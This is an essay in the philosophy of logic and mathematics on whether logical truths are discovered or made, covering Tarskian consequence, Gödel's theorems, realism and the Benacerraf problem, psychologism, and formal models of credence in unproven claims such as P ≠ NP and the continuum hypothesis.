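# Whether Logical Necessity and Proof Are Discovered or Made, and What This Means for Logical Uncertainty

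## Logical consequence, proof, and uncertainty about unproven claims

Logic is the study of what follows from what. If every prime above 2 is odd, and 17 is a prime above 2, then 17 is odd, and no discovery in physics or change of custom seems able to change that. Philosophers call such a truth logically necessary, meaning that logic alone rules out its being false. They have long disagreed about where this necessity comes from. Some hold that a person who proves a theorem finds something that was already true, others that human minds, languages or practices helped make it true. People also hold opinions, sometimes very confident ones, about mathematical claims that nobody has proved, which raises the related practical question of what would make such an opinion a good one.

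### Consequence and proof

A conclusion is a logical consequence of some premises when it cannot be false if the premises are all true. One popular explanation of this "cannot" derives from a 1936 paper by the logician Alfred Tarski, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*. It keeps the meanings of logical words, such as "not", "if", "every" and "some", fixed and lets the other words mean anything. An interpretation picks a collection of objects to talk about and a meaning for each non-logical word, and it is a model of some sentences if it makes them all true. The same encyclopedia's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* defines a conclusion as following from a set of premises exactly when every model of the premises is also a model of the conclusion.

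The argument "Some philosophers are musicians; some musicians are left-handed; therefore some philosophers are left-handed" is invalid, even though all three sentences are presumably true. If we read "philosophers" as even numbers, "musicians" as prime numbers and "left-handed" as odd, both premises are true (2 is even and prime, 3 is prime and odd) but the conclusion is false. One such interpretation is enough to show that the argument is invalid. Showing that a conclusion does follow is harder, because there are infinitely many interpretations, some with infinitely many objects, and nobody can check them one at a time.

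Proof avoids this problem. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or derived from earlier sentences by a stated rule. In the list below, the first three lines serve as axioms and the only rule is modus ponens, which allows the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B".

1. If 7 divides 91, then 91 is not prime. (axiom)
2. If 91 is not prime, then 91 has a prime factor below 10. (axiom)
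3. 7 divides 91. (axiom)
4. 91 is not prime. (from 1 and 3)
5. 91 has a prime factor below 10. (from 2 and 4)

Someone can check this list by comparing the shapes of the sentences, without knowing what a prime is. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that in a formal system, a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given finite list of formulas is a proof. To find a proof, a machine could work through every possible list in order of length. It would eventually reach a proof if there were one, but if there were none, it might run forever.

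For first-order logic, the account of "follows from" in terms of all models agrees with the account in terms of finite lists, though it is not obvious that they should agree. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", in which "every" ranges over objects and not over properties of objects. Its usual deductive systems are sound, meaning no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete, meaning every valid argument has a derivation. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic*, "all and only valid arguments are derivable". Completeness was the main theorem of Kurt Gödel's 1929 dissertation, according to the same encyclopedia's *Kurt Gödel*.

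Completeness guarantees that a derivation *exists*, but nobody need have written it down, and it may be too long for anyone ever to write. The dispute is more or less about whether the derivation is in some sense already there, or whether saying it exists is only a way of talking about what people would accept if they got that far.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, concerns the completeness of a set of axioms, which is different from the completeness of a logic. Any consistent formal system strong enough for a modest amount of arithmetic has an undecidable sentence, one that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sentence is undecidable only relative to a given system, and that another system can prove it trivially by taking it as an axiom. For this reason, it cautions against the common mistake of concluding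 that some truths are beyond all proof.

### Three unproven claims

Three claims make good test cases, because they stand in quite different relations to proof.

The simplest example is the claim that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is a 7. Known procedures would produce the digit, and the written calculation would prove or disprove the claim. Nobody has run a procedure that far, and nobody is likely to, since $10^{100}$ is much larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

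Whether P ≠ NP is the best-known open question in theoretical computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that for some fixed $k$ the number of steps grows no faster than $n^k$ as the problem size $n$ grows. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* in polynomial time. Splitting a large number into its prime factors is in NP, because multiplying the factors together is a quick check, but nobody knows a quick way to find them on an ordinary computer. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems in NP are not in P. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI. Nobody knows whether the usual axioms of mathematics are strong enough to settle it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson has nonetheless put his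 confidence that P and NP differ at 96%, according to Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas*.

A close relative of the claim now has a proof. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, differ in much the way that P and NP seem to. The test case is a quantity called the permanent, which is the determinant of a table of numbers with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Determinants are easy to compute. In late November 2026 Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI published AI-made proofs, checked in the proof language Lean, that permanents are not easy to compute. According to Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Anthropic's paper proves that the number of additions and multiplications needed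 for an $n \times n$ table must grow at least as fast as $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Any polynomial $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$, so the bound eventually exceeds it, however large $k$ is.

Many experts had seen this result as a prerequisite for settling P versus NP, but Quanta Magazine describes its implications for that question as open. The proof of Valiant's conjecture should presumably make people more confident that P ≠ NP, though the more firmly they already believed the conjecture, the smaller the increase can be. There is no agreed way to calculate it.

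The last example is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor showed in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. The hypothesis is that no collection has a size strictly in between. The standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are more than enough for ordinary mathematics. But if they are consistent, they cannot refute the hypothesis, as Gödel showed in 1938, or prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963. By the completeness theorem, the hypothesis is then true in some models of the axioms and false in others. More computing power will not help, because a proof or a refutation requires a new axiom and a reason to believe it.

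### What "objective" can mean

It is tempting to put the philosophical dispute as the question whether logic is objective. Unfortunately that word runs together at least three questions:

- Are logical facts mind-independent? That is, do they hold whatever anyone thinks, says or does, and whether or not anyone exists to think it?
- Does every logical question have an answer before anyone reaches it?
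- When two people disagree about logic, can only one of them be right?

Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. For example, people made up the rules of chess, so facts about chess are not mind-independent. Yet whether White can force a win from a given position seems to have an answer before any player works it out, and if two grandmasters disagree about it, one of them is mistaken.

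Some philosophers of mathematics hold that there are many universes of sets, none of them made by humans, and that the continuum hypothesis is true in some and false in others. If they are right, the facts about each universe are mind-independent, but the question of whether the hypothesis is true has no single answer unless we specify a universe. Two people who disagree about it may each be describing a different universe correctly.

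A question about what follows in a logical system can also have an answer in advance even if there is no single correct logic. Classical logicians accept "A or not A" for every sentence A, but intuitionists, who tie truth to proof, do not. A pluralist about logic can say that the rules of each system, once laid down, determine what follows in it, and still deny that one of the two camps must be wrong.

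Mathematicians who work independently usually reach the same results. This agreement is some reason to think that their questions had one right answer. It is much weaker evidence that the answers don't depend on us, though people often cite it to support the view that mathematical facts are discovered. Chess players also agree about whether a position is checkmate, even though people invented the rules of chess.

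### Credence before proof

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. One standard way to interpret the number is through betting, and *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) applies this interpretation to mathematics. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that a particular distant digit of π is a 7 regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is.

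Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. Most talk of probability instead concerns physical events that nobody has observed yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program you know but whose output you do not. If the program's input depends on a coin toss you did not see, thinking harder will not help, and somebody has to look at the coin. But you might be unsure only because you have not worked out what the program does, as when it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. You can then make progress by thinking, without any new observation. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein hold that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, in an abstract that appears in *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute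 (MIRI). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that a reasoner could know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe and still be unsure of most of what they imply.

Logical uncertainty requires you to give some weight to an outcome that is logically impossible. Before the program runs, you can imagine it printing either "even" or "odd", but one of these is impossible and you do not know which. Standard probability theory does not allow for this because it requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth and aware of every consequence of your beliefs.

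*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) points out that a probability in this sense measures a reasoner's uncertainty about a sentence whose truth value nobody has calculated. It does not describe any randomness in π, but it can change with new information. If all you learn about the $10^{100}$th digit is that it is odd, five candidates remain, and your credence in 7 should presumably go from 1/10 to 1/5.

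But what makes 1/10 the right place to start? The digit either is a 7 or is not, so judged on this one question the best possible credence is 1 or 0. MacFie accepts the point and concludes that it makes no sense to assess a credence on a single mathematical question. What one can assess is a method of answering many. Suppose that a reasoner pays a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), and faces the question "is it a 7?" for a great many distant digits. If a tenth of them are 7s, always answering 0.1 costs 0.09 on average, always answering 0 costs 0.1, and always answering 0.5 costs 0.25. No other fixed answer does better than 0.1. (Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 7s in the long run, though the digits computed so far behave that way.)

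This works well for digits. It is less clear how to handle P ≠ NP, which has no obvious set of similar questions to average over. The continuum hypothesis is a problem even for the betting account. MacFie notes that the outcome of a bet is undefined where there is neither a proof nor a refutation, so a bet on the continuum hypothesis would never be settled, at least under the standard axioms.

Philosophers disagree about what a credence in an unproven claim should match. Realists answer most directly that it should match a fact that already holds, which a proof would only let us see. Those who ground logic in human cognition look instead to how minds work. For Wittgenstein, a proof gives us a new rule to follow, which makes it doubtful that there was anything for the earlier credence to match. Conventionalists hold that logical truths rest on linguistic rules we have adopted, so a credence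 would be a guess about what follows from our own rules. Quine attacked the idea of truth by meaning alone, on which conventionalism relies, and treated logic as part of our total theory of the world, open in principle to revision. Researchers who build formal models of logical uncertainty have mostly proceeded without settling this dispute. Whether that is a problem depends on whether any of these views would change the credence a careful reasoner should assign.

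## The view that a proof reveals a fact that was already there

In his 1929 article "Mathematical Proof", the English mathematician G. H. Hardy compared the mathematician to a man who looks at a distant range of mountains and notes down what he sees. Some peaks are clear and others are hard to make out. To show someone else a peak, he points at it, either directly or by way of the chain of summits that led him to it, and a proof, in this comparison, is a way of pointing. *Later Wittgenstein on 'Truth' and Realism in Mathematics* (2023) reports that Hardy thought the analogy rough but not altogether misleading.

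The spectator conception of proof is the view that a proof only lets a reasoner see a fact that already held and would have held even if nobody had seen it. Hardy's mountains illustrate it well. The name echoes the "spectator theory of knowledge", a phrase the American philosopher John Dewey used for an idea he was attacking. Dewey thought that philosophers since the Greeks had modelled all knowing on eyesight, where light from an object affects the eye but looking doesn't affect the object. He objected that scientists find things out by experiment, which means by changing things. Whether or not he was right about physics, proof looks like the best case for the spectator conception, since proving that 17 is prime does nothing to the number.

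Hardy gave some examples. "Any number is the sum of four squares" is true, and "any number is the sum of three squares" is false, since 7 is not. "Any even number is the sum of two primes" is Goldbach's conjecture, now usually restricted to even numbers above 2. Hardy did not know whether it was true, but had no doubt that it was either true or false. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who discussed the article in his lectures, thought the comparison with physics extremely misleading, but many others have found similar comparisons natural. Gottlob Frege likened the mathematician to a geographer, and Bertrand Russell held that logic is about the real world just as truly as zoology is.

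### Goldbach's conjecture as an argument

This picture still needs an argument, and Goldbach's conjecture supplies one because a single even number is easy to check. For 28, we subtract each prime in turn and see whether a prime is left. Subtracting 2 leaves 26 and subtracting 3 leaves 25, neither of which is prime, but subtracting 5 leaves 23, which is. Only finitely many primes lie below any given number, so the test always ends. To explain what Wittgenstein was opposing, Crispin Wright's *Wittgenstein on Mathematical Proof* reconstructs the case for realism that most of us find natural, which goes roughly as follows.

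1. The series of whole numbers is a perfectly definite structure, and the even numbers are a sharply defined part of it.
2. Each even number above 2 either is or is not a sum of two primes, and a finite calculation would show which.
3. If each member of a sharply defined class definitely has or definitely lacks some feature, then there is a definite answer to the question whether they all have it.
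4. So Goldbach's conjecture is true or false, whether or not anyone ever proves or refutes it.

Wright imagines a deity who could check every even number and remember whether any had failed. We are finite and cannot check infinitely many numbers, so we have to find out indirectly. On this view, proof is "merely a kind of cognitive auxiliary".

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a good example of this indirectness. If there were a last prime, $N$, we could multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to $N$ and add 1. No number from 2 to $N$ divides the result, because each leaves a remainder of 1. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the result must have a prime factor larger than $N$, which contradicts the supposition. (With $N = 5$ the result is 121, which is 11 × 11.) The proof covers infinitely many numbers in a few lines. Wright points out that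 Goldbach's conjecture could not be true unless there were infinitely many primes. If $N$ were the last one, no sum of two primes could be larger than $2N$, and the next even number would be a counterexample. Someone wondering about the conjecture would therefore naturally take Euclid's proof as a discovery that the conjecture had passed one test.

Almost nobody disputes the claim about individual even numbers. The argument depends mostly on the step from "each" to "all". For a finite class, such as the even numbers up to 1,000, an answer about all of them is just a summary of the individual checks. For an infinite class, no one can complete the checks, and intuitionists reject the step for that reason. The realist can reply that if there is no vagueness about any individual number, it is hard to see where vagueness about all of them could come from. I think most mathematicians would find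 this too obvious to need stating, but it relies on thinking of the numbers as all existing at once, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

Goldbach's conjecture is also an unusually favourable case for the realist. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite calculation would expose it. So, as Justin Clarke-Doane notes in *What is Logical Monism?*, the conjecture must be true if it is consistent with the standard axioms of arithmetic. For anyone who finds this distracting, Clarke-Doane suggests the Collatz conjecture. It concerns what happens when you start with a positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, and to triple it and add 1 if it is odd. From 6 you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A number whose sequence climbed forever would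 be a counterexample, but no finite stretch of the sequence would show that it never comes back down. So the Collatz conjecture could conceivably be false without any calculation exposing it, and insisting that it has a truth value regardless takes more faith in the step from "each" to "all".

### Facts about an invented game

If the argument works, it shows that there is an answer before anyone reaches it, but not that the answer is mind-independent, because it leaves open what makes the number series definite. Wright mentions the ancient view that the world contains numbers much as it contains mountains and seas, and thinks that most philosophers of mathematics now regard this as a metaphor. A realist may need only the weaker claim that people can create, in thought, a concept of the number series definite enough to raise questions they don't know how to answer.

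Wright's example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). People invented the game, and a child can understand the rules perfectly without realising that the second player can always force a draw. When she realises it, we rightly say that she has found something out.

The game also contains less familiar facts. If the first player takes the centre and the second replies in the middle of the top row, the second player loses against good play. The first player takes the top left corner, which threatens a diagonal, so the second has to block at the bottom right. The first then takes the bottom left corner, threatening both the left-hand column and the other diagonal, and the second can block only one. The rules do not state any of this, and whoever invented them need not have known it, but the reply was a blunder before anybody noticed.

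"Invented" and "discovered" are therefore not exclusive, since people can invent rules and then discover what the rules imply. Much of the popular quarrel over whether mathematics is invented or discovered comes from not saying whether the rules or their implications are meant. Even Dewey could accept this. In *The Play of Ideas*, Dewey rejects the assumption that mathematical objects must form an independent realm, belong to the structure of space and time, or be merely mental. People make tools and works of art, which are real and have characters of their own, and Dewey thinks the same is true of mathematical objects.

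But noughts and crosses gives the realist only limited support. There are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board, so a computer can run through every possible game in moments, and somebody could check every truth about the game. The number series is infinite, and Wright identifies this as the difference between the two cases, since only in an infinite case could there be truths that nobody could check. The game shows that our rules can have consequences we haven't noticed, but it gives us no reason to think that they could settle a question which no calculation, however long, would settle.

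### Pinning down the numbers

A sceptic might say that arithmetic only *seems* independent of us because we cannot help working it out the same way each time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, answers with a thought experiment. Suppose a freak burst of neutrinos strikes your brain and convinces you that 2 + 3 = 6. Surely 2 + 3 would still not be 6, and you would be wrong, as a damaged calculator would be. The sceptic replies that you reached this verdict with your undamaged brain, and that the damaged version of you would insist just as firmly that 2 + 3 is 6 whatever anyone thinks.

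Yudkowsky agrees about what the damaged person would say but denies that it matters. We have to use our present brains to think about any imagined situation, including one in which we have strange beliefs about gravity, and nobody concludes from this that gravity depends on our beliefs. Likewise, the question "what is 2 + 3?" is not about brains. A calculator that worked out "what will I display when somebody presses 2 + 3?" would be useless, because any answer it displayed would be right.

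I think this disposes of the sceptic's argument, but it does much less to show that realism is true. Yudkowsky's evidence for realism is that two sheep and three sheep make five sheep, that rocks behave the same way, and that the transistors in a calculator produce the right total for both. So much agreement seems to call for a common explanation, but the explanation could be that sheep and rocks do not merge or vanish when we put them together, and that engineers built the calculator to match. Yudkowsky admits he has no idea where any further fact about 2, 3 and 5 would be.

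A later argument of Yudkowsky's is more useful because it bears on the claim that the number series is a definite structure. He explains how we manage to talk about the numbers and not something else. We start with 0 and say that every number has a successor. Two items that are each other's successors would fit that description, so we add that 0 is not the successor of anything and that no two numbers have the same successor. The chain that starts at 0 must now go on forever, but there could be other chains alongside it that run endlessly in both directions and never meet 0. The axiom of induction rules these out. Under this axiom, if 0 has a property, and the property always passes from a number to its successor, then every number has it. Belonging to the chain that starts at 0 is such a property, so every number belongs to that chain.

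Any two structures that satisfy all of these axioms match item for item, so no statement about numbers can be true in one and false in the other. For Yudkowsky, the axioms are how we identify the numbers, rather than assumptions about objects we had already identified. If that is right, Goldbach's conjecture has a truth value once we have said what we mean by "number".

The argument requires the induction axiom to cover *every* property. First-order logic ranges only over objects, and no set of first-order axioms that is true of the numbers can exclude the extra chains. The argument therefore needs second-order logic, which also ranges over properties but has no complete proof system. And if "every property" covers too few properties, the extra chains come back. Avner Ash and Justin Clarke-Doane, in *Intuition and Observation*, object similarly to attempts to settle the continuum hypothesis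 this way, on the grounds that second-order logic presupposes some set theory or something just as obscure. So we can pin down the numbers if we have already pinned down the properties. Most people are surer that they understand the whole numbers than the totality of all properties, which suggests that the argument may be using the less certain idea to support the more certain one.

### Knowledge of things that cause nothing

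Hardy's observer sees a mountain because light travels from it to his eye, but no light reaches him from the number 17. If numbers are objects outside space and time, it is not obvious how anybody could find out about them.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made this problem famous in a 1973 paper, "Mathematical Truth". The paper compares the sentences "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. The next two are 496 and 8,128, so the sentence is true.) The two sentences have the same grammatical form. If we also explain their truth in the same way, the second requires numbers to exist, just as the first requires cities to exist. But we know about cities because they affect us, through our eyes or through other people's reports, whereas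 numbers don't affect anything. So the most natural account of mathematical truth seems to make mathematical knowledge impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* adds that we can't easily accept one and reject the other, since people who are committed to mathematical truth turn out to be committed to mathematical knowledge as well.

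Benacerraf relied on a causal theory of knowledge, on which knowing about a thing requires some causal connection with it. This is a weak point, because I know that the sun will rise tomorrow even though tomorrow's sunrise has not caused anything yet. Panza (2014), in *On Benacerraf's Dilemma, Again*, observes that the dilemma has no standard version, partly because Benacerraf included so many ingredients that most of them seem inessential.

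Hartry Field gave a version of the objection that does not depend on the causal theory. Realists think that mathematicians' beliefs about mathematics are mostly true. That is a striking correlation between those beliefs and facts about objects with which mathematicians have no contact. If a woman in Lisbon were nearly always right about what a stranger in Osaka had eaten for breakfast, we would want to know how she did it. If it turned out that no explanation was possible even in principle, we would start to doubt that she was right so often. Topey (2020), in *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility*, argues that if a theory makes our reliability inexplicable, we have to give up either the theory or the beliefs. Hardly anybody will give up the belief that 1 + 1 = 2, so the argument threatens realism.

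It is hard to see how evolution could explain the correlation. Ash and Clarke-Doane consider an ancestor who sees exactly one lion to the left and exactly one other lion to the right. It was useful to conclude that there were two lions, but we can state that inference using only "some", "every", "not" and "is the same as", without mentioning numbers as objects. So natural selection might well have favoured people for being right about lions without favouring them for being right about an abstract object called 2.

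Field's challenge is less threatening to the more modest realist, who thinks of the number series as a structure we defined. This realist can say that we know facts about numbers the way players know facts about noughts and crosses, because we know the rules and can follow them. The realist must still explain why we are reliable about what follows from the rules, which Ash and Clarke-Doane treat as a puzzle in its own right.

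### Three attempts to explain our reliability

Kurt Gödel thought that we have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf replied that this explains nothing without an account of how the axioms do so. Ash and Clarke-Doane distinguish justifying a belief from explaining why its source is reliable. An intuition that an axiom is true might justify believing it, as seeing a piece of paper justifies believing that it is there. But we can also begin to explain why our eyes are reliable, and we have no comparable explanation for intuitions about sets.

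They also doubt that intuition is much like observation even as a justification, because observation is shared. Physicists who disagree about whether dark matter exists largely agree about the data, whereas mathematicians who think about foundations disagree even about the intuitions that serve as their data. Edward Nelson distrusted the induction principle, and Doron Zeilberger denies that every whole number has a successor. These are eccentric opinions, and both would presumably accept that 7 + 5 = 12. Disagreement about the axiom of choice is more respectable. The axiom has the intuitive consequence that of any two sets, either they are the same size or one is larger. It also has the counterintuitive consequence that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size.

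A more radical response to Field is that there is no problem to solve. In *What is the Benacerraf Problem?*, Clarke-Doane (2016) argues that no intelligible problem meets all the conditions philosophers have placed on the Benacerraf problem. Suppose that explaining our reliability means showing that our beliefs would have been different if the mathematical facts had been. Most realists think those facts could not have been different, so it is unclear what we would have to show. Suppose instead that it means showing that we could not easily have been wrong. If the facts are fixed, we need only show that we could not easily have had different beliefs, and we might be able to do that using psychology or evolution.

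This is ingenious, but it seems to leave something out. Imagine a hypnotist who makes a man believe that 1,009 is prime. She always implants this belief, nobody can resist it, and she chose it without considering whether it was true. The belief is necessarily true, and the man could not easily have been wrong, yet it still looks like a coincidence that he is right. David Liggins, in *The reality of Field's epistemological challenge to platonism* (2018), argues that Clarke-Doane has misunderstood what Field was asking. As Topey notes, philosophers have not agreed on what would count as a satisfactory explanation, so it is difficult to say which side has the better case.

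Clarke-Doane's response works only for beliefs that we could not easily have lacked. According to a summary of Clarke-Doane's later book, the challenge arises to the extent that we could easily have believed something else. This may not be a great worry for 1 + 1 = 2, but it is a serious one for the axiom of choice, since people's opinions about it seem to depend partly on where they went to graduate school.

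The remaining reply is full-blooded platonism, which Balaguer defends in *A Platonist Epistemology*. It holds that every mathematical object that could exist does exist, so every consistent theory is true of some structure. Mathematicians therefore don't need any contact with these structures to describe them correctly, as long as their theories are consistent. One application is the view that the continuum hypothesis holds in some universes of sets and fails in others.

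This answer is elegant, but two things about it are troubling. The first is that it reduces the problem without solving it, because we still need to know which theories are consistent. A theory is consistent if no derivation from its axioms ends in a contradiction, and there are infinitely many derivations. Decades of use without a contradiction are decent evidence of consistency, but we still want to know why our judgments about consistency are reliable.

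The other problem comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that the standard axioms of arithmetic, if they are consistent, cannot prove that they are. We can therefore add the sentence "these axioms are inconsistent" to them and still have a consistent theory. By Balaguer's principle, this theory is true of something, and it is in fact true of structures with extra chains, of the kind that Yudkowsky's induction axiom is meant to exclude. In these structures, an item beyond all the ordinary numbers stands in for a proof of a contradiction, but nobody could write that proof down because it would have no finite length. Ash and Clarke-Doane ask whether we therefore need a stricter test than consistency. They also mention the possible reply that, in such a structure, the added sentence is no longer about inconsistency. But this reply requires us to distinguish real proofs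 from the stand-ins, and there seems to be only one right way to do that.

### Independent facts without a single right answer

Ash and Clarke-Doane conclude that if mathematical reality is as plentiful as Balaguer thinks, then mathematical facts are mind-independent, but two people who disagree about them can both be right. They call the first claim "realism" and say the second means that mathematics lacks "objectivity".

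Their model is the parallel postulate of Euclid's geometry. It states that if a straight line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180°, the two lines will eventually meet on that side. This is true of Euclidean lines and false of the lines of hyperbolic geometry, where two such lines can go on forever without meeting. Both facts would hold even if there had never been any people. But in pure mathematics, the question "is the parallel postulate true?" has no single answer until we say which lines we are talking about.

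Ash and Clarke-Doane think that the same goes for the axiom of choice, and for a great deal of philosophy. They use this to explain our reliability. If we had grown up with different intuitions about sets, we would have had true beliefs about different set-like things. This explanation depends on the assumption that our intuitions determine what our words refer to. If "set" referred to one kind of thing regardless of our intuitions, people with the wrong intuitions would be mistaken. Given the assumption, the only interesting question left is the practical one of which concept of set to use for a given purpose.

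In *What is Logical Monism?*, Clarke-Doane applies this to logic. Logical monism is the view that there is one true logic. Classical logicians and intuitionists disagree about the sentence "either Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not". Clarke-Doane thinks that there is a classical consequence relation and an intuitionistic one, and that both exist if either does. Learning which of them English speakers mean by "follows from" would teach us something about English speakers.

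We can ask which geometry describes physical space, because light rays that start out parallel either stay the same distance apart or they don't. Clarke-Doane finds nothing in logic that corresponds to the light rays. Choosing the strongest or the weakest logic doesn't help, because the result of comparing two logics can depend on the logic we use to compare them. Clarke-Doane concludes that the facts do not settle what to infer from what. We still have to either infer the Goldbach sentence or not, but that is a decision about what to do.

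An observation refutes a physical theory only if the theory implies that we should have observed something else, and what the theory implies depends on which logic we use. If no logic is uniquely correct, then some questions about whether a theory has been refuted also have no single right answer, which is a lot to accept. Ash and Clarke-Doane embrace this consequence. They also recognise that their pluralism is a product of armchair reasoning, and leave open whether the question of pluralism has a single right answer.

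There must be some limit to this, and Clarke-Doane suggests a good candidate in a footnote. An ordinary computer can check whether a particular list of sentences is a proof in classical logic. Someone whose theory of arithmetic implied the opposite result would have to deny that a specific physical process had taken place. An intuitionist can reject classical logic and still agree that the list is a proof in it. So whether a given list is a derivation of a theorem from some axioms has one right answer, whichever logic we prefer. The claim that *no* derivation exists is harder, because it covers infinitely many lists, as Goldbach's conjecture covers infinitely many even numbers. Anyone who thinks that this claim must be true or false is again inferring, from the fact that each case has an answer, that the claim about all of them has one too.

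## Logic as a product of how minds work

Mathematicians may agree about proofs because they have the same kind of mind, rather than because they are all looking at the same fact. If the laws of logic are laws about how humans think, then working out what follows from some axioms is still a way of discovering something, but the discovery is about human minds.

Three views about logic and the mind can sound alike. Suppose an apple is either red or green, and it is not red. Then it must be green. Logicians call this pattern (A or B; not A; therefore B) the disjunctive syllogism. According to psychologism, it is valid because human minds work that way. Immanuel Kant and his successors held that nobody, human or not, could reason without rules of this kind. Penelope Maddy, a contemporary philosopher of mathematics, thinks that the pattern holds of apples and most other ordinary things, and that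 evolution probably gave us minds that pick it up. If human brains had developed differently, the inference would still be good on Maddy's view, though we might have missed it, whereas it is hard to see what would have made it good if psychologism were right.

### Psychologism and its critics

German-speaking philosophers fought over psychologism most fiercely between 1890 and 1914, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007). Both sides owed a good deal to John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* of 1843. Mill thought that the law of non-contradiction, which rules out a statement's being both true and false, was one of our earliest generalisations from experience. We notice that belief and disbelief are different mental states and that each excludes the other. (Mill also insisted that logic is about things and not about our ideas of them, and never reconciled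 the two.)

One simple argument for psychologism is that logic studies judgments and inferences, which occur in human minds, and psychology studies whatever occurs in human minds. Edmund Husserl replied in 1900 that similar reasoning would turn mathematics into a branch of psychology. Husserl's main arguments against psychologism come to roughly this:

1. Psychological laws are vague, hold only with some probability, and rest on observation.
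2. If the laws of logic were psychological laws, they would have these features too.
3. The laws of logic are exact and certain, and we do not need observation to justify them.
4. So the laws of logic are not psychological laws.

"Tired people make more mistakes" is a typical psychological law with many exceptions, whereas nobody thinks that modus ponens holds only for most people most of the time. But a defender of psychologism can reject the first premise. Moritz Schlick pointed out in 1910 that one could just as well conclude that some psychological laws, the logical ones, are exact. Gerardus Heymans rejected the third premise. He thought that, for the time being, we can say only that "probably all human beings reject contradiction", and that we are so sure of non-contradiction only because we test it on ourselves every hour of the day.

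Husserl also argued that if the laws of logic described how we think, nobody would ever commit a fallacy. Heymans answered that people who seem to reason badly have misunderstood the premises, and reason correctly from what they took them to mean. This is sometimes true. But if we may always reinterpret the premises until the reasoning comes out right, no observation could count against the claim that people think logically, which is a problem for a supposedly empirical law.

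Gottlob Frege's objection is stronger, because it works even if psychological laws are exact:

1. A psychological law tells us when people take a statement to be true or an inference to be valid.
2. People can take a false statement to be true, and an invalid inference to be valid.
3. So no psychological law settles which statements are true or which inferences are valid.

If psychologists found that everyone accepts the inference "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained", they would have found an exact law of human thought. The inference would still be invalid, because a burst pipe could make both premises true and the conclusion false. Frege added that any advice based on such a law could only be to go on thinking as we already do, and so could not help us criticise our habits.

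Benno Erdmann, Frege's chief target, identified truth with general agreement, which is hard to believe for ordinary facts such as whether a street is wet. Christoph Sigwart replied more subtly that only opinions and assertions can be true or false. The planets moved as Newton described long before Newton, but on this view there was no *truth* about it until somebody formed the thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schlick agreed, and also denied that an abstract idea has any object outside the idea itself. Sigwart's point is fairly harmless, since it accepts that the planets moved that way before anyone thought about it. Schlick's addition matters much more for mathematics. If it is right, there is neither a truth nor a fact to discover before anyone thinks of a theorem, and the spectator conception of proof is mistaken.

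### Beings who reject our logic

Erdmann held that the laws of logic are necessary only for beings who think the way humans have thought so far. He thought we cannot prove that these laws govern all possible thinking. God might have a different logic, and since human thought developed from something simpler, it might develop further and come to need different norms. Erdmann saw no reason to expect this further change, but would not rule it out.

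Frege imagined meeting creatures who denied our logical laws. They might accept both that 17 is prime and that it is not, and see no need to choose. Erdmann would apparently have to conclude that their laws hold for them and ours for us. Frege thought we would consider them insane. We would want to know which of us was right, and we could not find out from a theory that describes only what each group accepts.

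We may have mistranslated beings who seem to say that 17 is not prime. If their words mean what we mean by "17 is odd", they accept nothing that we deny. Wilhelm Jerusalem defended relativism about logic in a similar way, arguing that two species with completely different minds would have no judgments in common. This avoids the problem of a single thought being true for them and false for us, but it also removes the conflict between their logic and ours. Without a conflict, it is unclear why we should call theirs a rival logic.

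Husserl thought the conflict was incoherent, because non-contradiction is part of what "true" means. Jack Meiland replied in the 1970s that a relativist can replace "true" with "true for humans" and "true for them". The two claims then don't contradict each other, just as a berry can be food for one species and poison for another. Husserl's argument therefore persuades only people who already reject relativism. Meiland's own objection to Erdmann was that if our logic sets the limits of what we can think, we could hardly come to think that a different logic was possible.

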